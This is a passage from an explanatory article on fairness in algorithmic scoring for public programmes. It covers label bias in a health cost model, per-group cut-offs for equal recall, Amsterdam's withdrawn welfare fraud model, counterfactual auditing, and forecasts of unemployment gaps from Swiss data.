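Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that the usual fairness criteria often harm the people they are meant to protect. Their main example is diabetes screening. A test takes patients' time and money, and earlier research suggests it is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. In survey data on 18,000 US patients, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients were above that level. Screening 85% of each group would mean lowering the cut-off to about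 1% for white patients and raising it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests that were not worthwhile, and some Asian patients would miss tests that would probably have helped them.

Equalising false negative rates has a similar effect. With a single cut-off, the test would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Separate cut-offs could bring both figures to 0.7%, but only by missing more Asian patients.

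This is a strong argument where nothing is scarce, because screening one patient takes nothing from another and the right decision for each person follows from their risk. It is weaker for a programme with a limited number of places. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recognise this and give a second example, in which a court has $10,000 to spend on rides for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Black residents live farther from the court, so their rides cost more. The budget could produce at most 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides would produce 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that neither choice is the correct one. They object to imposing a criterion without considering what would be lost, which here is 20 appearances.

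Narayanan argues that the debate about criteria rests on a category error, because it looks for fairness in the statistical properties of an algorithm when fairness belongs to the whole system of organisations and people that makes decisions. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their decisions more than judges in mixed urban counties did. Within a county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the score would have missed the disparity between white and Black defendants across the state. Narayanan adds that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits, but as far as he knows none has let outsiders test whether the software predicts job performance.

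The Kentucky case shows the limits of an audit, but audits can still be useful. If a score misses the people in group A who have the need, no caseworker or course can make up for it. Narayanan himself accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics, though not as constraints that a system must satisfy. His criticism is also weaker against the outcome gap, which is a property of the whole programme. But he would say that how large a gap to accept is a question for democratic politics, which no scholar's definition can settle.

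In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects to what he calls formal fairness, which is assessed only at the moment of decision. He argues that even a perfectly accurate risk assessment would lead courts to detain Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, because discrimination has created the conditions that raise their risk. His alternative, substantive fairness, would reduce the differences in risk beforehand, for example through better access to education and housing, and lower the stakes of the decision, for example by responding to high risk with support instead of detention. He would keep formal criteria for cases in which neither kind of inequality is present.

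Detention is a punishment, so part of the argument changes when an office uses the score to allocate help. An accurate score then gives more places to the group with more need, which is close to what Green wants. His advice to lower the stakes still applies. An employment office could offer a cheaper service, such as a job search workshop, to people who miss out on the course. But the office has 180 places to fill now, and better schools would take years to change who needs them. Green's approach gives the office little help in choosing those 180 people.

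### What people would give up

An agency can ask people how much total benefit they would trade for a more equal result. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote in 1959 that people cannot usefully rank their values in the abstract, but discover them by choosing between actual policies. This suggests asking people to choose between specific options with numbers attached.

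Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did this with the court rides. They showed 144 Americans five ways of spending the budget, with the number of people of each race who would avoid jail under each. Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular option gave half the rides to Black residents, who made up half the population in the example.

*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study for GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance and finds most of its applicants through Google adverts. In San Diego County, about 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but under the default settings Spanish speakers made up about 7% of the applicants the adverts brought in. In autumn 2020 the researchers ran English and Spanish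 adverts in alternating four-hour blocks and found that the Spanish ones cost more per application, so reaching more Spanish speakers on a fixed budget of about $400 a day meant fewer applicants overall.

They then surveyed 2,000 Republicans and Democrats, of whom 1,532 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each respondent compared six ways of dividing the budget in pairs, making 15 choices. The researchers randomly varied how many English speakers the programme would give up to reach one more Spanish speaker. For 626 respondents, this number was either three or six, based on the advert results. The other respondents saw invented numbers, which helped the researchers to separate a preference for efficiency from a preference for English speakers.

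| Share preferring the most applicants overall | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| One Spanish speaker costs three English speakers | 26% | 46% |
| One Spanish speaker costs six English speakers | 27% | 48% |

These figures are weighted to match the US population. Most people in both parties would give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers, and Democrats most often favoured a share close to 23%. But when Koenecke and colleagues asked the same people whether they would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most in both parties chose the English speakers. That question is about individual applicants and leaves out the overall shares, which many respondents seem to have cared about. An agency that asked only that question would have concluded that the public wanted efficiency.

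GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget to make the share of Spanish speakers roughly match their share of people in poverty. The survey is weaker evidence about what food assistance applicants want, since it was in English and did not target them. The researchers had also told respondents about the 23% figure, which may have drawn their answers towards it. The study concerned who applies, not whether the gap in hunger or hardship narrows afterwards.

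Survey answers may also depend on the budget. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a planner who must choose whether to give ventilators to the patients who are worst off or to those who would gain most. As ventilators become scarcer, the planner shifts towards those who would gain most. If the public thinks the same way, an agency whose budget has been cut would need to survey people again. In the food assistance survey, doubling the price of reaching a Spanish speaker hardly changed the answers, but the daily budget in the question stayed the same.

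## Auditing the score before launch and in live use

Whichever gap an agency wants to close, it needs a score that finds the people in need in each group. To check this, the agency first examines the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. It then compares how well the score works for each group, changes the list if the score works badly for one of them, and repeats the comparison after launch.

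### Whether the label measures need

Agencies rarely have a direct record of need, so their models predict a proxy for it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a model that used the cost of medical care as the proxy.

The score helps US health systems choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

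The score was fair as a prediction of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($35,541 and $34,059 a year in the top 5% of scores). But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some insured patients from getting care, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also play a part.

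To estimate the size of the bias, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who tests a score only against its own label will miss this kind of flaw. If need is defined as high future spending, a Black patient with badly controlled diabetes and low medical bills does not count as needing help, so leaving her out does not lower recall. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results. The same flaw could arise in the invented employment office if its label were "still registered as unemployed". People who gave up and stopped registering would count as successes, and if more of them were in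 group A, the score would understate group A's need.

To see how much the label matters, the researchers trained three models on the same data with different labels, again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
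| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An agency could defend any of these labels, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. But the Black share of the group was nearly twice as large under the last label as under the first.

Doctors did little to make up for the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

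The company that makes the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction in the score's bias. They hoped to build the improvement into a later version, but had no results on whether patients' health improved.

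The day after the study came out, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group asking it to show that its product Impact Pro was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* and Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In a July 2024 memo, the state's financial regulator told insurers to test outside data and AI systems for bias before using them, as Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reported. The memo covers underwriting and pricing, so it does not set rules for how insurers choose patients for extra care.

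Researchers have also looked for ways to catch a biased label with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returns to the health cost case with a method called AEquity, which compares possible labels on a small sample. The study concludes that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, is enough to identify the least biased label. This would let an agency compare labels before paying for a full model.

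How good a label is depends on what it is meant to measure. The Los Angeles label, a new case or jail booking, is a poor measure of who commits crimes because some neighbourhoods have more police than others. Rodolfa and colleagues argue that it is the right label for their programme because the office acts on a plan only after a new case.

Leaving race out of the model does not protect against any of this, since the health score already excluded it. Including race can help the disadvantaged group when other records are less complete for its members. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a disease risk score that uses family history, which was under-reported more for some racial groups than others. Without race, the score underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted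 risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

### Comparing groups at the real cut-off

Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, used the labour market records of more than 300,000 German jobseekers to build models predicting who would be out of work for over a year. The models performed well overall but could be considerably less accurate for vulnerable groups.

Kern and colleagues also compared policies that gave priority to people at very high, high or medium risk, and found that the choice could greatly affect fairness. The Austrian employment service planned to concentrate its support on the medium-risk group. Its model gave women lower predicted chances of finding work soon, so giving priority to people with the worst prospects would favour women, while giving priority to the medium-risk group could leave them out.

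The cut-off also affects fairness. Kern and colleagues describe a study of the Flemish employment service by Desiere and Struyven, in which jobseekers who were migrants, disabled or older were more often wrongly classed as high risk, although the model did not use those characteristics. The difference was largest at the strictest cut-offs. Desiere and Struyven call this discrimination, but Flemish caseworkers use the scores to decide whom to contact first, and for many jobseekers a wrong classification just means an earlier call. Auditors therefore have to test the score with the cut-off and policy that the agency will apply, and record whether a wrong selection helps or hurts the jobseeker.

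### Balancing recall

The Los Angeles team measured recall among the 150 people the office could plan for. Recall was similar for Black and white people, but Hispanic people were considerably under-represented compared with how often they returned. The team corrected the list by giving each group its own cut-off.

The method requires older records with known outcomes. Suppose the invented employment office has last year's records, from before the course existed, for 1,000 people in each group. As before, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B had the need. With one cut-off for everyone, the 180 places would have gone to 150 people in group A, of whom 98 had the need, and 30 in group B, of whom 24 did. Recall would have been 24.5% in group A and 12% in group B.

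To correct this, the office ranks each group by score in a separate list. It works down each list and records, at each name, the share of the group's people in need covered so far. It can then see how long each list must be to reach a given recall.

| Recall in both groups | Places for group A | Places for group B | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 20% | 120 | 60 | 180 |
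| 24.5% | 150 | 80 | 230 |

The office has 180 places, so it takes the top 120 people in group A and the top 60 in group B. Of the 180 people selected, 120 have the need, compared with 122 before. If the office can pay for 50 more places, it can instead keep group A's original list and extend group B's to 80. The following year, it keeps both lists the same length and fills them with the highest-scoring new jobseekers in each group.

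The other option is to set recall in proportion to need. Need is twice as common in group A, so the office keeps group A's recall at twice group B's and raises both in small steps until the places run out. In this example, the result is almost identical to the original list. If 30% of offers to people in need lead to a job in each group, equal recall leaves an outcome gap of 18.8 points and the original list leaves one of 17.8. So a list that fails an equal-recall audit can narrow the outcome gap more than one that passes.

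The Los Angeles team gave the City Attorney's Office both options, each with a larger programme or the same 150 places.

| Option | People selected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | 150 | 72.7% |
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | 70.7% |
| Recall in proportion to need, same size | 150 | 70.7% |
| Equal recall, larger programme | 218 | |
| Recall in proportion to need, larger programme | 228 | |

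In the larger programme with equal recall, every group's recall came as close as possible to 0.81%, the highest of any group on the original list. In the larger programme with proportional recall, recall stayed at 0.66% for white people and rose to 0.80% for Hispanic people and 1.04% for Black people. These targets imply that Black people returned about 1.6 times as often as white people, and Hispanic people about 1.2 times.

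With the programme kept at 150 places, the original list included 109 people who returned and each corrected list included 106, a drop of two percentage points in precision. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The uncorrected model found 104 when the team tested it on data from the second half of 2017, which did not exist when they built it.

The same-size options also moved places between groups. Both selected many more Hispanic people than the original list. Equal recall selected fewer Black people than the original list, although Black people had the highest rate of return of the three groups, while proportional recall selected about as many. Rodolfa and colleagues left the choice to the office as a matter of policy and judgement.

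Some researchers object to separate cut-offs because such cut-offs treat two people with the same risk differently. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any method of trading accuracy for fairness does the same thing less visibly. If an agency picks a fairer but less accurate model, someone whom the more accurate model would have selected misses out, and nobody can identify when this happened. The reply shows that avoiding group cut-offs doesn't avoid the trade, though it doesn't show that the trade is worthwhile. Legal scholars disagree about whether US law allows such cut-offs.

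Both options assume that the plans work equally well for everyone, which Rodolfa and colleagues say needs validating.

### How much accuracy the correction costs

A difference of three people in one city might be due to chance. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports tests of the same correction in four other settings. Three came from work with government agencies: mental health outreach to people recently released from jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing inspections in San José, California; and support for pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for donations.

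They tested the correction on people whose outcomes had not been used to set it. They trained models on data from one period, used the next period to choose a model and the length of each group's list, and then applied those list lengths to a third period. They repeated this across several years.

Before correction, recall was unequal in every setting. The gaps ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a 250% disparity in El Salvador involving pupils who were old for their grade. Correction greatly reduced the gaps and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

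Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani suggest that the loss is small because places are scarce. When an agency can serve only a few people, most of those just above and just below the cut-off have the need, so swapping one for another loses little. They expect a larger loss where an agency can serve more people, or where the model predicts much worse for one group. In the second case the loss can be very large, as in the earlier example where 91% of the places went to a group about which the agency knew almost nothing. The German results suggest that employment services should check for this.

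The correction was also less stable for small groups. In Johnson County, recall for Black people came close to recall for white people and stayed there. The result for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, varied more from year to year. It varied even more when the researchers picked a separate best model for each group, probably because the model that looks best on a small group often does so by chance. An agency with a small minority group should therefore expect its balanced list to drift and check it more often.

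### Amsterdam's recheck

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications to flag those that might be wrong and needed investigation. The city tested the score carefully, corrected it, and then found that the errors had moved to other groups. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and documents and designed their own tests, which the city ran on its confidential data. Their article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives the results.

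This was a punitive use of a score. Investigators could ask for bank statements, call applicants in for interviews and visit their homes, which could be very stressful for people who had done nothing wrong. Harm therefore came mainly from false positives. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them explicitly a protected characteristic, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

The first version gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

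| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly picked for investigation, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

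The city corrected the training records instead of using separate cut-offs. When it retrained the model, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled "worth investigating" and more weight to those without the label. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakens the link between nationality and the label in the records, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a bad application.

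In tests on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But the difference in the last measure in the table grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, though the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were barely more likely to find a real problem than under the old process. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the system.

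Part of the failure came from the training data, in which more than half of the past applications were labelled "worth investigating", while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such records overestimates how many applications need investigating, so a cut-off of 0.56 flags too many. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have changed which groups bore the errors.

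Lighthouse Reports has no firm explanation for the reversal. One clue is that caseworkers had made errors in the same direction under the old process, wrongly investigating women more often than men and, apparently, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. The model learned from their past decisions, and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Investigators also decided which flags in the pilot were wrong, so their habits may have affected the audit as well as the model. Applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023, and three months of data is too little to rule out chance.

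The evidence has limits. When the city reran its analysis, it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The model had replaced the old process, so nobody could compare the two during the pilot. The reported dates of the pilot also differ, with the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register giving April to July 2023.

That entry lists the system as out of use, but its text, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was the finding before the pilot, and a reader who relied on the entry would not learn why the city stopped. The pilot served its purpose because the city had decided in advance what it would measure, measured it on live cases and acted on the result within a few months.

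### Why a service that works spoils its own audit

Amsterdam could check its flags because investigating an application does not change whether the application was correct. A score that allocates a helpful service is harder to check, because the service changes the outcome that auditors would use to identify need.

In the earlier employment office example, an auditor who arrives after six months sees only who is out of work at that point.

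| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Had the need before the course | 400 | 200 |
| Had the need and got an offer | 80 | 40 |
| True recall | 20% | 20% |
| Found work because of the course | 8 | 12 |
| Out of work at six months | 392 | 188 |
| Out of work at six months and got an offer | 72 | 28 |
| Recall according to the records | 18.4% | 14.9% |

The 20 people whom the course helped now look as if they did not need the offer they got. More of them are in group B, so the score seems to give group B too little priority. If the office rebalanced the list on this evidence, it would take places from group A, which has twice the need and got less out of the course.

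*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school that uses a score to predict who will fail an exam. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even if the score perfectly predicts who would fail without help, the records will show more false positives among boys. The same happens if both sexes attend but the tutor is effective only with boys.

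Coston and colleagues also simulated an agency correcting a score using records of observed outcomes. They generated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk. Treatment cut the risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. Before the correction, the score performed equally well for both groups when judged against what would have happened without treatment. They then applied a standard correction to equalise error rates in the observed outcomes.

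The false negative rate here is the average shortfall of the score below 1 among people who have the bad outcome. Measured against recorded outcomes, the correction raised this rate to 0.63 in both groups. Measured against what would have happened without treatment, the rate rose from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the group that had received more treatment and 0.64 in the group that had received less. The correction therefore harmed the group that was already getting less help.

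Coston and colleagues prove that when a score is equally accurate for both groups in the records, it is also equally accurate in terms of need only if certain quantities balance. These quantities balance if people with the same risk are equally likely to get the service in every group, the service leaves every group with the same rate of the bad outcome, and some further conditions hold. An agency worried about unequal treatment can't assume either of the first two conditions.

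In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022), Mishler and Dalmasso apply the argument to the launch. Agencies introduce scores to change decisions, and the new decisions change the outcomes. A score that meets a criterion such as equal recall in the old records may therefore fail it once in use, even if the population stays the same. A new disparity after launch may come from a worse score, a change in the population or the programme's own success, and the agency cannot tell which from the raw records.

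### What to compute instead

Mishler and Dalmasso, like Coston and colleagues, recommend measuring fairness against what would have happened without the service. Recall and precision are then again calculated using the definition of need from the employment office example. For people who received help, the auditor estimates need from similar people who did not.

For each person, let r be the estimated probability of the bad outcome without the service. The auditor fits a model for r using only people who went without it. Then, for each group:

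recall = sum of r over the people selected ÷ sum of r over everyone

precision = average of r over the people selected

If group A's estimates add up to 400 over all 1,000 jobseekers and to 80 over the 120 people with an offer, recall is 80/400, or 20%, and precision is 80/120, or 67%, regardless of what happened to those people afterwards.

The weakness is that everything depends on the model for r. Coston and colleagues reduce the risk with a method called doubly robust estimation. For people who received the service, the auditor keeps r. For people who did not, the auditor replaces r with

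r + (actual outcome − r) ÷ probability of going without the service

where the actual outcome is 1 if the person had the bad outcome and 0 if not. Suppose a jobseeker has an r of 0.6, and three in four people like her get the course. She went without it and stayed unemployed. Her figure becomes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or 2.2. If she had found work it would be 0.6 − 0.6 ÷ 0.25, or −1.8. These make no sense as probabilities, but averaged over many people they correct the errors in r. She counts heavily because she also stands in for the three similar people whose outcomes without the course nobody saw. The average comes out right if either the model for r or the model of who gets the service is right.

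Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. They compared a model trained on all the recorded outcomes with one trained only on calls that staff did not investigate. When they judged both models against the recorded outcomes, the first did better and the second seemed poorly calibrated by race. Staff had investigated Black families more often, which lowered the chance of another call about them, so the second model seemed to overestimate their risk. With the doubly robust estimates, the second model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, and the first underestimated the risk for both.

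They also checked the models on children whom the agency later removed from home, presumably among the most serious cases. If staff investigated half of all calls, the first model would have screened out nearly half of these children's cases, and the second 27%. This check assumes that social workers are good at judging which children are at risk.

The method has three requirements that agencies often can't meet in full. The first is that serving one person must not affect another's outcome. Coston and colleagues think this is reasonable for child protection investigations, but it fails for job programmes if participants take jobs from other people.

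The records must also contain everything that influenced both who got the service and what would have happened without it. This is difficult when people can decline the service. In the French counselling trial, many of those who did not enrol had found a job or were about to, so a model that estimated need from their outcomes would underestimate it. An employment office can avoid this by comparing people who were and were not offered the service, instead of those who did and did not take part.

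Finally, everyone must have some chance of going without the service. A strict cut-off violates this because everyone above it gets an offer, leaving the auditor nobody similar to compare them with. In the employment office, the auditor would have to fit the model for r to the 1,820 people below the cut-off and extrapolate to estimate the risk of the top 180.

The office could use records from before the launch, as it did to balance recall, though these go out of date as the job market changes. It could also allocate a few of the places near the top of the list by lottery. Some high-scoring people in each group would then go without an offer, but the office could see how people like those it selects fare without the course, and could check recall again each year without counting people the course helped as wrong predictions.

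## Forecasting the effect on group gaps before launch

An audit does not show how using a score will change the outcome gap, but an agency can estimate the change before launch from records it already holds. Zezulka and Genin gave a formula for this estimate, proved it correct under certain conditions, and tried it on Swiss unemployment records.

### The formula

The method sorts each group into types of people with the same recorded characteristics. For each type, the agency needs to know what share of the group it makes up, how often its members had the bad outcome in the past under each service (including no service), and how likely they are to get each service once the score is in use. In symbols:

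P_post(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x)

Y = 1 means the bad outcome, a is the group, x is the characteristics and d is the service. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after launch. The sum runs over every combination of x and d. The first two terms come from old records, and the third is the agency's statement of how the score will change decisions.

Suppose the new rule in the invented employment office gives jobseekers without a recent job a 20% chance of taking the course and everyone else no chance.

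| | Share of group | Out of work without the course | Out of work with the course | Chance of the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no recent job | 50% | 60% | 48% | 20% |
| Group A, recent job | 50% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Group B, no recent job | 20% | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| Group B, recent job | 80% | 15% | 9% | 0% |

Among people in group A without a recent job, the forecast rate is 0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 60%, or 57.6%. For the whole group it is 0.5 × 57.6% + 0.5 × 20%, or 38.8%. The same calculation for group B gives 19.4%. Without the course, the rates would be 40% and 20%, so the office should expect the course to narrow the gap from 20 points to 19.4.

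The formula uses past outcomes separately for each service to avoid the problem with the child protection model, which was trained on all the recorded outcomes. Genin and Zezulka's slides, *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, describe a hospital model which learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records showed this pattern because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to admit could have sent those patients home. Employment records can mislead in the same way if the jobseekers with the highest predicted risk used to get the least effective programmes.

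### What has to hold

Zezulka and Genin prove that the formula gives the correct rate for each group under five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded outcome of a person who got a service is the outcome that service leads to, before and after launch | One label, such as "vocational training", covers very different courses |
| Unconfoundedness | The records include everything that affected both who got which service and how they fared | Caseworkers sent the most motivated people to training and never wrote that down |
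| No unprecedented decisions | The new rule sends nobody to a service that people like them never received before | No woman had ever taken a course that the new rule offers to women |
| Stable effects | A service works as well as before for people with the same characteristics | Participants take jobs from others, or a course grows and has to hire weaker teachers |
| No feedback | The mix of people who register stays the same | People who found work through the programme lose it and return with different records |

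Zezulka and Genin call the second assumption "rather strong". It would hold if a computer made every decision using only the recorded characteristics, but in most agencies caseworkers decide. The Swiss records make the assumption more plausible because they include each caseworker's rating of how employable the client was.

They concede that the last assumption is strictly false, but hope the error is small because far more people are in work than out of it, so the service's decisions change the pool of new jobseekers only a little. They acknowledge that a deep recession could break the last three assumptions at once, but do not count this against the method because they want to know what the new rule would change if everything else stayed the same.

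The French counselling trial is a warning about stable effects, because a forecast based on participants' records would have missed the displacement.

### The Swiss simulation

The data cover people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin kept the German-speaking cantons, which left 64,296 people, and ran the simulation on a randomly chosen half, 32,148. They counted people as long-term unemployed if they were out of work for 12 consecutive months after their programme began. They gave people without a programme an estimated start date and dropped those who had found work before it. Otherwise, people who found a job quickly would have made "no programme" look effective.

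They first estimated how each of six programmes would affect each person, using the doubly robust method described in the previous section. The table gives each programme's average effect compared with no programme.

| Programme | People in it | Effect on long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer courses | 446 | −11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 423 | −11.1 points |
| Language courses | 723 | −5.3 points |
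| Personality training | 582 | −1.8 points |
| Employment programmes | 321 | +1.8 points |
| Job search programmes | 5,868 | +3.4 points |

The other 23,785 people were in no programme. Seven in ten programme places were in job search programmes, which made long-term unemployment more likely. The three most helpful programmes had room for only 5% of jobseekers.

Next, Zezulka and Genin fitted three risk scores without using the caseworkers' information. The first had no fairness constraint. The other two included a penalty for letting sex explain differences in the score, intended to bring one closer to statistical parity and the other closer to equal opportunity. All three classified about 64% of people correctly.

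They then ranked everyone by risk and filled the programmes from the top of the list. The risk score does not determine which programme a caseworker picks, so they simulated two extremes. In the first, each person got whichever programme with free places was estimated to work best for them. In the second, the choice was random. The table shows long-term unemployment in the first simulation.

| Score | Women | Men | Gender gap | Gender gap with five times the places |
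|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual assignments in 2003) | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points | |
| Unconstrained | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

Under every score, both women and men did better than in 2003, but the equal-opportunity score left a slightly wider gap between them than the service had without any score. Compared with the unconstrained score, it left about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment.

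### Why the constrained scores did worse

Women in the data were more likely to stay unemployed. The unconstrained score reflected this and was roughly calibrated for both sexes, so women tended to rank higher and got more places on the courses that worked. The score also failed the usual fairness tests. At a cut-off of 0.5, recall was 17 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the share predicted to become long-term unemployed was 11.6 percentage points higher.

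The constraints pulled women's scores towards men's. This understated women's risk, moved women down the list and left the two sexes with roughly equal numbers of places on effective courses. Unemployment fell by similar amounts for both, so the gap barely changed. With five times as many places, there would be more places than jobseekers, so the ranking would mainly decide who got the effective courses, and understating women's risk would do more damage.

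In Zezulka and Genin's figures, the constraints changed who benefited but had almost no effect on how many people did. The overall long-term unemployment rate was 38.6% under all three scores. With five times as many places, it was 34.6% under the unconstrained score and 34.5% under the other two. These figures do not support the claim in their abstract that the constraints also undermine efforts to lower overall long-term unemployment.

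The citizenship gap started much larger, at 15.8 points (51.5% of non-citizens against 35.7% of citizens). Ranking by the unconstrained score cut it to 9.5 points, and ranking by the equal-opportunity score, which the researchers had constrained only for gender, cut it to 9.7. An agency that forecast only the gender gap would have missed the largest change.

The choice of programme also mattered. Using the unconstrained score and assigning programmes at random lowered overall long-term unemployment from 41.4% to 40.0%, about half the fall achieved by assigning the best available programmes.

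### Highest risk first or middle risk first

The results so far come from simulations based on the Flemish approach, in which people at the highest risk come first. The simulated rule gives the score more influence than it has in Flanders, where it only helps staff decide whom to contact first. Zezulka and Genin also simulated a version of the Austrian plan that served people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk before everyone else.

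The simulation did not support the argument, made by supporters of the Austrian plan, that expensive programmes do little for people with very good or very bad prospects. Overall long-term unemployment was 38.6% whether places went first to people at the highest risk or, as under the Austrian rule, to those in the middle. The gender gap was slightly smaller with the highest risk first, at 3.2 points compared with 3.4, or 0.9 compared with 1.2 with five times as many places. Putting the highest risk first did most for married non-citizens, who tended to have the worst outcomes, while the Austrian rule did slightly better for groups that were already better off.

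The real Austrian system, AMAS, used two predictions to sort people into three groups. The top group had more than a 66% predicted chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months, the bottom group had less than a 25% predicted chance of at least 180 days' work in two years, and everyone else was in the middle. One input, an "obligation to care", lowered a person's predicted chances. Zezulka and Genin (2023) point out in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* that it could apply only to women. The system's designers defended this input as a reflection of how care work is divided.

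According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the bottom group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. The Swiss estimates suggest that this exclusion could matter a great deal, since vocational training was among the programmes that helped most.

Austria no longer has the system. The employment service, AMS, began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to introduce it nationwide in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found it lawful because caseworkers kept the final decision. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020 and that its head, Johannes Kopf, has said it will not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public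 Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) is therefore mistaken in describing the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use".

### How far to trust the forecast

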